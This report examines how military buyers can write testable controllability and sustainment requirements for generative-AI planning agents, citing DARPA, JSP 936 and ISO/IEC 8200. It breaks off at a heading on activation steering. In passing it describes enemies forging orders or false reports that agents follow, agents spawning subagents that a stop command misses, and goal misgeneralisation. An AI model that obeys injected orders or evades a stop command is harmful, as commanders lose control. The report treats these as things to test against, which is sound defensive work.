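# Controllability and long-term sustainment requirements for military AI systems

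## What defence programmes ask of AI, and why commercial products do not settle it

Armed forces write requirements for artificial intelligence (AI) much as they do for vehicles and radios, stating what a system must do, in what conditions and for how long. Two requirements, controllability and sustainment, matter especially when the system rests on generative AI, which produces text, images or plans on request. Controllability means that a person or another external agent can intervene in a system's operation to redirect, limit or stop it. Sustainment is the work of keeping a fielded system usable: monitoring, updating, retesting, supply and finally disposal. Defence organisations buy capable commercial AI products, but a product's good performance in an office is little evidence of how it will behave when communications fail or an enemy feeds it false reports, and no evidence of who will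 maintain it in fifteen years' time.

### From a model to a planning assistant

Most current systems start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. Suppose an officer at an army headquarters asks a planning assistant how to resupply four units by morning without using a certain bridge. A language model on its own will return plausible text. To get a plan that fits the actual stocks and roads, developers build an agent around the model. An agent is a system that plans, uses tools and acts over many steps towards a goal. This one looks up fuel levels in a database, measures routes on a map, drafts a schedule, finds that one convoy would arrive too late and drafts a new schedule. The Cipher Brief's *Before the IC Trusts AI*, an opinion article about the US intelligence community, lists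 mission planning and logistics among the fields where AI is already used.

Developers can also divide the task among several agents that exchange messages, which is called a multi-agent system. One agent might handle routes, another fuel, and a third reports of enemy activity. An inference step is one run of a model that produces an output, such as a decision or a message. A single request may take a few dozen steps, and an operation lasting several days may take thousands.

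In most multi-agent products, a central planner, often itself an AI agent, or a prewritten script assigns tasks and collects results. *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), a call for research proposals on large groups of agents from the US military's agency for high-risk research, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), accepts central planning for predictable business processes but gives several reasons against it where an enemy interferes. The planner is a single point of failure. As a mission grows, it eventually involves more information than the planner's model can handle. News of any change has to reach the planner before it can send back a revised plan, and a compromised planner can spread errors to every agent. In the headquarters example, a broken link to the planner would leave the depots without instructions even if every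 agent there still worked. The reasoning is persuasive, but the document solicits work on the alternative, and the programme's first phase is meant to compare the two designs.

Another choice is between open-weight and closed models. The user of an open-weight model has its parameters, the numbers set by training, and can run it on its own computers, whereas a closed model is available only through its supplier's interface. To control an agent, engineers can read and alter an open-weight model's internal activations, the values it computes as it works. If the model is closed, DARPA expects them to work from outside, through the agent's memory, permitted tools and assigned role. The choice also affects upkeep, because the supplier of a closed model can withdraw the version on which the headquarters tested its assistant.

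### Targets, requirements and rules

US documents on these subjects now mostly call the Department of Defense the Department of War, a secondary title that federal officials have used since an executive order of September 2025 (Military Times, *Senate committee backs Department of War name change*, 2026). Older policies keep the older name. The House of Representatives passed a bill in July that would make the new name law (AP, *House votes for Department of War renaming as part of an annual defense bill*, 2026), and in October the Pentagon was still urging Congress to keep the provision in the final text (UA.News, *Pentagon urges Congress to enshrine Department of War name*).

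A statement that an AI system "must" do something can be more or less binding depending on who wrote it. At DARPA, an individual programme manager usually sets the research targets. By the third phase of DICE, for instance, agents are meant to keep to their assigned roles for 10,000 inference steps while under attack. DARPA picks such figures because they lie beyond present practice, and it excludes proposals that promise mainly incremental improvement. Until someone reports a result, the figure is evidence only of ambition. A team that misses it may be dropped when DARPA reduces the number of teams, but no military unit goes without equipment because of the miss.

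An acquisition requirement applies to a system that a military organisation intends to buy. A service states what its units need, its acquisition office turns that need into a specification and a contract, and the supplier has to show that the product complies. For the planning assistant, a requirement might set how soon it must produce a usable plan after losing a data link, and in what share of trials. If the assistant falls short, the buyer can reject the delivery.

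Policy rules come from the department's leadership, Congress or the president, and apply to every programme within their scope, whichever supplier wins the contract. For example, a rule might require a named official to approve a certain use of AI without setting a standard for how well the software performs.

A single document often combines research aims, policy and binding contract conditions. DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), a standing invitation for research ideas, sets out the research aim of making AI "trustworthy" and "understandable". It also repeats the department's policy that the results of fundamental research should stay open to publication as far as possible. Under its binding contract condition, a bidder for a procurement contract needs a cybersecurity certificate, must hold the level named in the contract for as long as the work lasts,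 and must pass the duty on to subcontractors who handle the protected information. This condition protects information on the contractor's own computers and does not cover how an AI system should behave.

A research target becomes an acquisition requirement only when a body other than the research agency decides that the property is worth paying for and rewrites it in a form that binds a supplier. Matt Turek, then deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024) that the agency typically works very early in the research pipeline. Its results pass to other offices, such as the Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office, or into commercial products that the military later buys.

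### AI Forge

The broadest recent list of what US defence and intelligence agencies want from AI research comes from the AI Forge programme. DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian funder of university research, developed the programme in close collaboration with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with AI companies on testing. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for such a programme. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the launch statement of 1 June, presented the programme together with a report on "critical AI challenges".

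That report, DARPA's *AI Forge*, draws on a January 2026 workshop where eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies agreed on the problems. It groups the problems into three research thrusts, each with five challenges. Interpretability means making a system's behaviour and decisions understandable to people, so that the officer can find out why the assistant avoided a road. Control covers techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". This is broader than controllability because it includes doing the right thing when nobody intervenes. Adversarial robustness means performing as intended under deliberate attack, for example when an enemy plants a false report of a blocked route.

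Requirements writers can use the list to identify subjects, but not as a source of wording. Each challenge is a "driving question" with a page or less of background, and none of the fifteen sets a threshold that a system could pass or fail. The projects are also small. DARPA's June request for information described university-led efforts of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform, gives a first-round cap of $1.5 million per project, including labour and overheads. The non-profit Riverside Research handles the applications, and a Governing Council picks the winners and sees their results demonstrated after twelve months.

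DARPA planned to revise the challenges every six months. The first revised list, which GovSignals put online ahead of a schedule due on 23 October, cuts the challenges from fifteen to nine and adds a fourth thrust, AI assurance, which concerns the grounds for trusting a system. It also puts much more emphasis on time than the June list did. One challenge is to "maintain defensible mission assurance over time", and another is to keep AI secure and available through compromise and disruption. A specification that cites "the AI Forge challenges" is therefore already ambiguous unless it names the cycle. By the time the new list appeared, CAISI had also become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

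Results will take longer. DARPA's *AI Forge* programme page counts nearly 130 responses to the request for information, and GovSignals' *AI Forge* reports that the first application round has closed. But GovSignals lists 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. Its page still describes the original three thrusts, so these figures may be out of date. The funding has become more definite. A departmental press release of October 2026, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age of Science*, names AI Forge, at $40 million, among the first subjects of an agreement between the department and NSF. That sum would pay for 26 projects at the first round's cap, if none went on administration or computing.

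### Whether companies neglect these problems

The case for public funding rests on the DARPA report's claim that military needs such as certification, secure connection to old equipment and action faster than people can supervise offer companies no immediate commercial payoff. The report calls the resulting problems "underfunded and under-explored" but gives no figures for what companies spend on them. The claim is an inference from companies' incentives, and it holds much better for some of the fifteen challenges than for others.

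Companies do put effort into security. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 that let government evaluators test their models before and after release, including in classified settings. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers had frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the models were capable of. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, names cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons as the dangers, so the evaluations mainly examine how a model might help somebody do harm. The headquarters could not tell from a clean result whether its planning assistant would still respect the ban on the bridge after six hours without a data link.

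Commercial and military needs overlap most on the security of agents. A bank that lets an agent handle its accounts needs to confine the agent's actions, trace where its software came from and resist an attacker who keeps probing for weaknesses, and all three are among DARPA's challenges. Companies have also helped with defence research when the government paid for it. In the CSIS interview, for example, Turek describes a DARPA programme on deceptive inputs to AI, in which Google researchers helped build defences that DARPA then released as open-source tools. But few civilian customers would pay for an agent that can work across several levels of secrecy without carrying information from one to another, or for evidence detailed enough to satisfy a military certification official.

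The report's milder claim, that these properties are "not the primary focus of private industry", is therefore credible, but it remains unproven that they are "underfunded" in general. The companies at the January workshop also had a stake in the question, because DARPA's programme page says they can gain greater "national security credibility" and help shape how the government will verify AI systems. A buyer would do better to consider each property separately and check whether ordinary customers already pay for it.

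The best argument for the commercial route is upkeep. Turek observed that passing a technology to a company is sometimes the most efficient way to spread it through the department, because a company with other customers has a business model that pays for support, and the military avoids some of its usual trouble in funding maintenance. This is a considerable advantage as long as military and civilian customers want the same thing. Most civilian users of a language model welcome a newer version, but a headquarters, which would be a small customer with an unusual request, may want to keep a version unchanged for years after spending months testing it.

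### Two meanings of lasting

In this field, terms such as "long-term" and "sustained" can refer to endurance within a mission or to a long service life, and a requirement that mixes up the two is impossible to test. Endurance within a mission means that an agent still follows its role and orders after thousands of steps. A long service life means that the organisation can still operate, repair and approve the system years after buying it.

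DARPA's DICE programme addresses endurance within a mission. Its announcement says that agents often lose coherence over repeated exchanges even when they do well on short tasks. In *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2026), a prospective bidder asked whether alignment had to hold for hours, days or weeks, and DARPA answered that the programme counts inference steps, not clock time. That suits research, because the strain on an agent comes from the number of exchanges, but it doesn't tell a commander how many hours the agent must stay aligned. 10,000 steps last less than three hours at one step per second, but almost a week at one step per minute. An acquisition requirement that borrowed the DICE step count would therefore also have to state the rate.

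Over its service life, an assistant faces different problems from those within a single mission. Maps and message formats change, new kinds of equipment appear in the reports, and the assistant slowly becomes less accurate even though nobody has changed it. This gradual change in data or behaviour is called drift. Suppliers also withdraw models, and researchers find security flaws that require an update. Simulator tests can measure endurance within a mission in days or weeks, but no test before delivery can show that a supplier will still exist in 2045, so the buyer needs contract terms, fallback options and a plan for retesting.

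Controllability and sustainment are linked because a new model behaves differently from the one it replaces. If the headquarters replaces the model in its assistant in the third year, the earlier measurement of how long the assistant keeps to its orders applies only to the old system.

DARPA's profile *Susmit Jha* says that the programme manager, a computer scientist who joined the agency in August 2025, seeks "steerable generative AI and controllable multi-agent systems", with emphasis on resilience, long-term sustainment and adversarial robustness. Steerability is how reliably a model's behaviour changes as intended when the operator's goal, limits or context change. Resilience is the ability to recover quickly after a fault, loss or disruption.

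In the planning assistant, these properties depend on one another. When the officer reopens the bridge and closes a road, a steerable model changes the plan to match. In a multi-agent system, every agent concerned has to take up the change, including one that was cut off when the order went out, so control over the group depends on resilience. Without robustness, steerability becomes a weakness, because an assistant that follows instructions faithfully will also follow an order forged by an enemy. Sustainment is needed to preserve these properties through updates, since a patch that closes a security hole may also alter how the model responds to orders.

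Jha's sentence describes a research interest and was not meant to bind suppliers. It gives no measure for any of the properties and does not specify what kind of durability "long-term sustainment" means, though in defence usage "sustainment" normally refers to service life. A buyer who wants these properties has to set the conditions, the numbers and the method of proof.

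## Writing a requirement that can be tested

A principle such as "humans remain in control" becomes a requirement only when a test could show that a product fails it. Public commitments often don't meet this condition. In June 2026 the US department launched Agent Network, in which AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". No test result could show that it had broken this promise, because the promise doesn't specify any behaviour or limit to test against.

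*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) proposes supporting such a promise with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The claims in the case serve as the specification. The paper reviews 240 documented testing practices and concludes that this record cannot support broad claims about how a whole system of agents will behave. Narrower claims may be possible if the methods mature, for example that a system performs acceptably within a bounded set of missions. A requirement therefore has some chance of being proved if it covers one behaviour in stated conditions, but very little if it covers the system in general.

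### Five properties and their metrics

European ministries have a common starting point in the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper by experts from industry, academia and defence ministries. The agency, an EU body, offers it as "food for thought", so it isn't binding. For writing requirements, the paper is useful mostly for its separate annex, which defines 47 properties and, where possible, suggests how to measure them. For 15 of them, including autonomy, predictability and observability, the "metrics" entry is "None". The five properties that matter most here all have something listed, but the entries vary greatly in usefulness.

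| Property | Definition in the annex | Suggested metric | Use in a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability | A human or another external agent can intervene in the system's functioning | Two ISO/IEC documents | None until the buyer builds a measure |
| Governability | The system follows its intended functions and allows appropriate human interaction, detection of unintended consequences, and deactivation | Seven examples, from data quality to stakeholder satisfaction | Weak: they mostly measure the organisation around the system |
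| Robustness | The system keeps its intended level of performance "under any circumstances" | Measure delays and errors, introduce errors, simulate attacks | A list of test activities without a pass mark |
| Resilience | The system quickly recovers its operational condition after an incident | Mean time to recovery | Good, once the buyer defines "incident" and "recovery" |
| Maintainability | People can easily keep the software running and adapt it | A maintainability index or a similar model | Fair for ordinary code, poor for a foundation model |

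Only resilience has a numerical target that a supplier could fail to meet. The governability metrics are the most disappointing, because governability has a concrete definition. That definition comes from NATO's Principles of Responsible Use and includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Yet the sample metrics cover such things as data lineage, security incidents and the share of projects that follow ethics guidelines. Incident response time comes closest to measuring that ability. An organisation could score well on most of these metrics even if the off switch on its planning assistant did not work.

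Robustness has the opposite problem, since no supplier can test "any circumstances". The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936, defines the word less strictly, as the ability to handle inputs outside the intended design and "respond appropriately". Suppose half of the fuel reports stop arriving at the headquarters. The European definition would require the assistant to produce schedules as good as before, while the British one would let it warn the officer and decline to plan for the depots that had stopped reporting. If a contract requires "robustness" without defining it, the buyer and supplier may disagree about which of these was sold.

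Software engineers calculate the maintainability index from features of source code, such as its length and the number of branching paths. The index could show how easily programmers can change the assistant's database connections, but it is little help in assessing the foundation model, whose behaviour depends on billions of parameters that nobody edits by hand. A timed task would be more useful to the buyer. The contract could require the support team to add a new map format, retest the assistant and return it to service within ten working days.

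The agency's entry for controllability contains two different ideas, intervention in a working system and a tester's ability to manipulate inputs and conditions to observe a specific response. A supplier could satisfy the second in the laboratory and still leave the duty officer with no means of intervening, so the contract has to specify intervention while the system is in service.

### What ISO/IEC 8200 adds

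The annex refers readers to two documents for a measure of controllability. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC 8200, 2024) is the more specific. The annex labels it a Technical Report, but ISO/IEC list it as a Technical Specification. The difference matters in a contract because a specification, unlike a report, may contain requirements that a supplier can comply with or breach. This one includes clauses on requirements, levels of controllability and testing, although its drafters intended it primarily as guidance.

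Its main contribution is to divide intervention into parts that an engineer can specify. A controller is the authorised human or other external agent who intervenes. A control point is the part of the interface where the controller can act, such as a switch or a software function. In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over. A safe state has no unwanted consequences or loss of control and does not lead to either. The cost of control includes the time, energy and other resources that an intervention uses, as well as its side effects.

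At the headquarters, these terms bring up decisions that the word "controllable" leaves open. The contract should settle whether the day officer and the night officer can both stop the assistant during a handover, or neither can. If the screen freezes and nobody can tell whether the agents are still sending requests, the system is in an unsafe state even if the agents are idle, because ISO/IEC class every uncertain state as unsafe. The buyer therefore has a reason to specify what the officer must be able to see, for example that the display shows each agent's current task with a delay of no more than five seconds. The European annex has no metric for observability, so it would not have prompted such a clause.

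ISO/IEC's definitions supply the structure of a requirement, but the buyer still has to choose the numbers. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) describes how the car-safety standard ISO 26262 goes further. It grades controllability in four classes, C0 to C3, according to how easily a driver could avoid harm by reacting in time. These classes assume an attentive driver, so the standard cannot apply directly to highly automated cars. The scale may also be a poor fit for military systems, because an officer supervising a dozen agents at three in the morning may not be that attentive. Any grade of controllability depends on an assumption about who is watching and how closely, and the requirement should state that assumption.

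### Stating the conditions of use

The buyer needs to know whether a test result will hold in conditions other than those tested. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which it should work. For the planning assistant, the ODD might consist of one region's road network, up to eight units, three message formats, runs of up to 72 hours and data links that fail for no more than ten minutes at a time.

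JSP 936 bases its testing rules on the ODD. Teams must demonstrate the AI's performance across the whole domain, including boundary conditions and realistic edge cases, and its safe behaviour when inputs fall outside it. In practice this calls for two requirements, such as that the assistant must still produce a usable plan after nine minutes without a link, but after eleven need only fail safely, for instance by marking its last plan as out of date. Once the system is in service, the unit must monitor its surroundings to check that they still match the ODD.

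When the armed forces buy robots and autonomous systems from the civilian market, the ministry also requires the team to identify the "military delta", the gap between the civilian and military ODDs, and test how far performance drops across it. JSP 936 does not extend this rule to purely digital systems, but it suits the planning assistant just as well. A commercial logistics agent usually has a steady internet connection, current maps and honest reports from its depots. The headquarters has to plan for jamming, destroyed bridges and an enemy who sends false fuel figures. Each of these differences should lead to a test condition.

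The ministry decided against a dependability scale, so buyers will not find a grade such as "dependability level 3". Instead, it demands confidence in proportion to how much users rely on the system, so the same language model could need very different evidence for two different jobs. The directive covers decision-support tools for logistics planning but not low-risk office tools. This arrangement is sensible, but it leaves the risk owner, the official who answers for the consequences, to choose the required figure. The principle of "globally at least equivalent" can help. If human planners at the headquarters miss one delivery in fifty, and the army accepts that rate, the assistant should miss no more than that. This comparison requires records of the human planners' performance, which few headquarters are likely to keep.

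In ordinary software, engineers trace each system requirement down through more detailed ones to the code and the test, and back up again. JSP 936 accepts that machine learning often breaks this chain at the most detailed level, because no line of code corresponds to "avoid the bridge". Developers must then show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the higher requirement. This takes access to the training process, which a buyer who builds on somebody else's foundation model usually lacks. Such a buyer has to rely on another rule, which requires suppliers who use third-party software to argue convincingly that it has not undermined confidence in the product. Tests of the finished system then provide nearly all the buyer's evidence. The ministry therefore recommends that every requirement state how it will be verified and include a meaningful measure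 of acceptable performance.

Copying parts of the directive into a contract would go against that advice. For example, the ministry requires units to monitor AI performance "at an appropriate rate". CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* objects that this wording does not yet translate into concrete terms, even though a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use. A contract for the assistant could require a weekly test on a fixed set of 200 planning problems and an alert if the score falls by more than three percentage points.

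Some systems will not be able to meet every rule, and the ministry allows departures, which it calls tailoring. The team has to assess and manage the risk that each departure creates. For example, if the supplier of a closed model refuses to disclose its training data, the headquarters might accept the gap and restrict the assistant to proposing plans that an officer approves. Tailoring is useful as long as the team records the departure before the tests, because changing a requirement after the product has failed it lowers the standard.

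The directive, JSP 936, dates from November 2024, and the ministry undertook to review it at least every two years, so a contract should cite the version it relies on. In 2026 the UK's Defence AI Centre published a handbook with templates and checklists for applying the directive. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* summarises the handbook for suppliers, who should expect to provide evidence about the whole system as well as the model. In June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas in which organisations struggle to apply the directive, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*.

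### Human judgement in US and NATO policy

The best-known US rule, Directive 3000.09, applies to autonomous weapons and would not cover a planning assistant for moving fuel, but its central phrase appears in discussions of every kind of military AI. The 2023 version requires such weapons to be designed so that the people in charge can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes that wording and reports that a presidential memo of June 2026 ordered an update to the directive to account for AI's new capabilities. A specification that cites 3000.09 should therefore give the version's date.

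"Appropriate" is not a threshold, and people disagree even about which systems the rule covers. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), Tan complained that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The phrase "human in the loop" is hardly clearer. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, covers a targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, in which the Pentagon describes current practice as a human initiating actions and anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

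A requirements writer can avoid the phrase by specifying who does what, using a scale such as the five-level one for weapons that the European Defence Agency reproduces. At level 3, a program selects targets and a human must approve each attack. Testers check that no attack starts without approval, and that the person approving had enough time and information to refuse. At level 4, the program selects and engages targets while a human supervises and can override or abort. Testers measure whether the supervisor notices a wrong engagement and aborts it in time, which is much harder to demonstrate.

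NATO's governability principle is easier to convert into a test because it contains a trigger (a system shows unintended behaviour) and an action (disengagement or deactivation). The buyer still has to define "unintended" and set a time limit. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre's *AI Handbook* instructs military leaders to ensure compliance with NATO's principles and links them to procurement. A product standard would help more, and a NATO review board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI when the UK Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936.

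### Making "the operator can stop the system" testable

Suppose the headquarters now runs a version of its assistant in which several agents send movement requests directly to the depots. The draft specification contains the sentence "the operator can stop the system". Any product that can be unplugged meets this requirement. The figures below are illustrative, but the reasoning behind each would also apply in a real programme.

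The writer first identifies the operator and the place where the operator acts, which ISO/IEC calls the controller and the control point. Here the controller is the duty logistics officer or a named deputy, and the control points are a button on the planning screen and a physical switch in the server room. Two control points are needed in case the screen has failed.

"Stop" needs a careful definition, because cutting the power halfway through a plan might leave two convoys with orders and two without. The headquarters wants a safe state in which the agents send nothing more, the last plan the officer approved stays in force, and the log is preserved for the investigation. The stop command also has to reach every agent. Richard and colleagues point out that agents may add subagents after certification, so a command sent to a fixed list of recipients could miss some of them.

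The writer bases the time limit on the damage a late stop would do. For example, a depot might start loading 60 seconds after it receives a request, and a clerk might need 40 seconds to cancel one by radio. The clerk has to wait until the agents stop sending messages, because a new request might overwrite the cancellation. If an agent sends a bad request just as the officer presses the button, the agents therefore have 20 seconds to stop. The writer halves this to leave a margin and sets the limit at 10 seconds. The supplier must measure from the officer's confirmation of the command to the last message that any depot receives, because measuring only how fast the screen displays "stopped" would understate the time.

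The test conditions come from the operational design domain (ODD). Stopping a freshly started assistant on a perfect network is easy, so the trials must include long runs, full load and poor links. Long runs also matter because, as Richard and colleagues argue, an agent that retains memory is not quite the same test article a week later, even if nobody has changed the software.

The next two parts of the requirement are the success rate and the confidence level, which people often confuse. The success rate is the share of stop commands that must work. The headquarters accepts 99% because the clerk can fall back on the radio, but a weapon without a fallback would need a much higher rate. The confidence level limits the chance that an inadequate system passes the test. At 95% confidence, a system with a true success rate below 99% has at most a 5% chance of passing. Meeting that limit takes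 299 independent trials if no failures are allowed. A mean stopping time is a poor substitute for these two numbers because an average of four seconds can hide an occasional stop that takes five minutes.

The finished requirement reads:

> When an authorised officer confirms a stop command at either control point, every agent, including any that another agent has started, shall stop sending messages and using tools within 10 seconds, leave the last approved plan in force and preserve its log. The system shall meet this requirement with up to 12 agents running, after 1 to 72 hours of continuous operation, and with link delays of up to 2 seconds and message losses of up to 10%. The supplier shall demonstrate success in at least 99% of attempts, at 95% confidence, on the configuration it will deliver.

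This requirement needs three others alongside it. An assistant that stopped itself every few minutes would pass easily, so a second requirement should limit unprompted stops. A third should cover a complete loss of the link, when no command can arrive, and a fourth should require that an enemy cannot forge the command. The test plan has to spread the trials across the conditions, because 299 repetitions of one scenario would provide very little evidence about the others. When the supplier changes the model, JSP 936 requires the team to test existing behaviour as well as new behaviour, which means repeating at least some of the stop trials.

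The clock starts when the officer confirms the command, so the trials do not test whether a tired officer would notice that anything was wrong. Richard and colleagues warn that buyers cannot infer human oversight from an operator's presence alone. If the headquarters relies on the officer to catch errors, it needs a separate requirement for the time between a visible error and the decision to stop, tested with real officers.

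### Availability and the price of a rollback

Availability is the share of time in which authorised users can use a system when they need it. The European Defence Agency gives a formula that buyers of military equipment have long used:

Availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR is the mean time to recovery. Suppose the planning assistant runs for 500 hours between failures. If the usual remedy is to restart it and check the data connections, which takes 2 hours, availability is 500 / 502, or 99.6%. If the fault instead lies in a new version of the model, the support team has to restore the old version, reload its settings, repeat the key tests and obtain permission to resume. This takes 72 hours, so availability is 500 / 572, or 87.4%. The time between failures is the same in both cases, but the expected downtime over a year of continuous service rises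 from about 35 hours to about 46 days.

Most systems would need both restarts and rollbacks. If one failure in ten needs a 72-hour rollback and the other nine need a 2-hour restart, the mean recovery time is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 72 = 9 hours, and availability is 98.2%. The rollbacks account for four-fifths of the lost time. To reach 99% availability with 500 hours between failures, the mean recovery time must be no more than about 5 hours. If every recovery took 72 hours, the assistant would have to run for 7,128 hours between failures, or almost ten months. Keeping the previous version installed, tested and approved is likely to be a cheaper way to reach 99% than making the assistant fourteen times more reliable.

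The formula gives a misleading answer if the contract defines failure badly. Computer departments tend to count a service as available when the server responds, but a planning assistant can respond promptly and still send a convoy over the forbidden bridge. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that credible but incorrect outputs from generative AI may mislead operators into poor decisions, and for the headquarters such an output is a worse failure than a blank screen. If the contract counts it as a failure, recovery time has to include the period before anybody notices. An error that goes undetected for 48 hours and takes 2 hours to fix gives an availability of 500 / 550, or 90.9%. Recovery time also has to include review, because under JSP 936 a unit that finds an operational system behaving outside acceptable bounds must take it out of use until the appropriate authority has reviewed it.

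An average also doesn't show when an outage occurs. A single 72-hour rollback could make the system unavailable for an entire three-day operation, even in a year with good average availability. The contract should therefore set a maximum outage length as well as an availability target, and require a way to plan by hand during outages.

### Whether detail delays useful systems

Some people in defence oppose requirements as long as the one above. Their first objection is that AI changes quickly. CSIS observes that Britain has no separate route for acquiring software or AI, so AI inherits assumptions designed for hardware. A navy can fix the dimensions of a ship's engine for decades, but a team that spends two years negotiating clauses about a language model may find that the supplier has withdrawn it. Testing is also a burden. Forty requirements with 299 trials each, repeated after twelve monthly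 updates, come to more than 143,000 trials a year, and the trials that involve real officers cannot run overnight on a server. Small companies may decide not to bid. During the delay, units continue to plan by hand and make errors that nobody counts as a consequence of waiting.

The UK Ministry of Defence shares some of this concern, even though its own directive, JSP 936, is demanding. In the cover note, the Ministry describes many of the requirements as an "ideal end state" and tells organisations not to "inadvertently handicap" research and development. It adds that some systems can tolerate some wrong outputs if the overall result is acceptable, and that assurance which ignores this may unnecessarily sacrifice the gains of AI.

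Supporters of detailed requirements reply that vague ones cause delay too. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which accepts that the US military must field AI faster than before, attributes the slow adoption of many AI systems to uncertainty in development, testing, assurance, acquisition and requirements. An official who does not know what evidence would be enough has good reason to delay approval. CETaS's *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* presents effective assurance as a way to integrate AI rapidly. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testing during development, describes early tests of areas such as human-machine teaming and emergent behaviour as critical to avoiding costly rework.

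*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) emphasises that many AI systems are probabilistic, dependent on their data and difficult to evaluate exhaustively. A successful demonstration is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for conventional software. A buyer who relies on a demonstration of the planning assistant may discover during an operation that it has no stop function, and have no contractual right to a repair.

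Both arguments describe real mechanisms, and deciding which matters more would require comparing delays and failures across programmes with loose and detailed requirements. For now, the stronger case is for requirements that are detailed about outcomes and loose about design. A clause that prescribes a particular model, memory structure or number of agents will be dated within months and may exclude a better product. Of these, the stop requirement mentions only the maximum number of agents, and it would apply unchanged to next year's model. Not every feature needs 299 trials. The headquarters could reserve that effort for the few failures it could not tolerate, such as ignoring a stop command or using a forbidden route, and leave the layout of the schedule to ordinary user feedback.

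## Steering a single model and measuring whether it follows

An officer who supervises a planning assistant will far more often want to change its goal or limits than to stop it. For example, the southern road may close, or fuel for the field hospital may become the top priority, and the officer will want the assistant to adjust for that while leaving the rest of the plan alone. Engineers can make such changes through instructions, the agent's memory, further training or the model's internal activations. Each of these methods requires deeper access to the model than the one before, but deeper access has not so far meant better control.

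### Instructions, memory and further training

Users can give instructions to any model, including a closed one. The officer's order goes alongside stock figures, maps and doctrine in the context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces an output. The model itself does not change. The method requires little beyond testing the wording and the computing time for a longer context.

The effect of instructions on difficult choices depends heavily on the model. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) tested four small open-weight models on 62 scenarios about medical triage, the sorting of casualties by priority. Each instruction defined a trait, such as fairness, and asked for decisions that showed a high or a low level of it. The researchers combined accuracy on high and low targets into one score (the harmonic mean, or F1), so that a model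 could not do well by always leaning the same way. Llama 2 13B scored 43.8 without instructions and 74.7 with them. Its score rose to 84.3 when the researchers ran it ten times per scenario, five with the target instruction and five with its opposite, and counted each choice made under the opposite instruction as a vote against that choice. Falcon 7B scored 41.3 without instructions, 42.1 with them and 42.4 with the voting method. These models date from 2023, so the scores are out of date, but the gap between the two should concern anyone who plans to replace a model, because instructions that steer one model may have no effect on its successor.

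Instructions also share the context with everything else the agent reads. A message from a depot may contradict the officer's instructions, by accident or because an enemy wrote it, and the model has to work out which to follow. In its DICE announcement, DARPA therefore tells bidders not to rely only on fixed prompts or output filtering to keep agents in their roles over thousands of steps.

Memory editing requires access to the software around the model but not to the model itself, so it works with closed models too. An agent stores notes between steps, such as "bridge closed until further notice", and retrieves them later. An engineer or a control program can correct a note or prune old material from the context, and the next inference step starts from the new version. This takes little computing, but finding every trace of the old fact is hard. If the agent has already used the note to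 write a summary that sends all northern convoys the long way round, deleting the note leaves the summary in place. Pruning can also remove something the agent will need later, such as the reason for a limit.

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by training it further on examples of the desired behaviour. Engineers need access to the parameters or a tuning service from the supplier. They also have to collect good examples, pay for the computing and repeat earlier tests, because training on one behaviour can alter others. The effect lasts without instructions in the context, so fine-tuning suits requirements that rarely change, such as message formats.

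Fixing a model's behaviour during training works badly when a commander's wishes change. DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), which announces a programme on delegating difficult decisions to algorithms, uses self-driving cars as an example. Developers decide during training how much risk a car will take, which may be reasonable where the rules of the road rarely change. But rules of engagement and a commander's intent differ between situations and can change within one.

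A fine-tuned model can also learn a different goal from the one intended. Suppose every training example that avoided a bridge also happened to take the shortest remaining route. The model may have learned to prefer short routes rather than to avoid the bridge, and nobody will notice until the two goals conflict. DARPA's AI Forge report calls this goal misgeneralisation, and lists it with goal misspecification, in which the training objective itself fails to capture what people wanted.

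### Activation steering and role vectors

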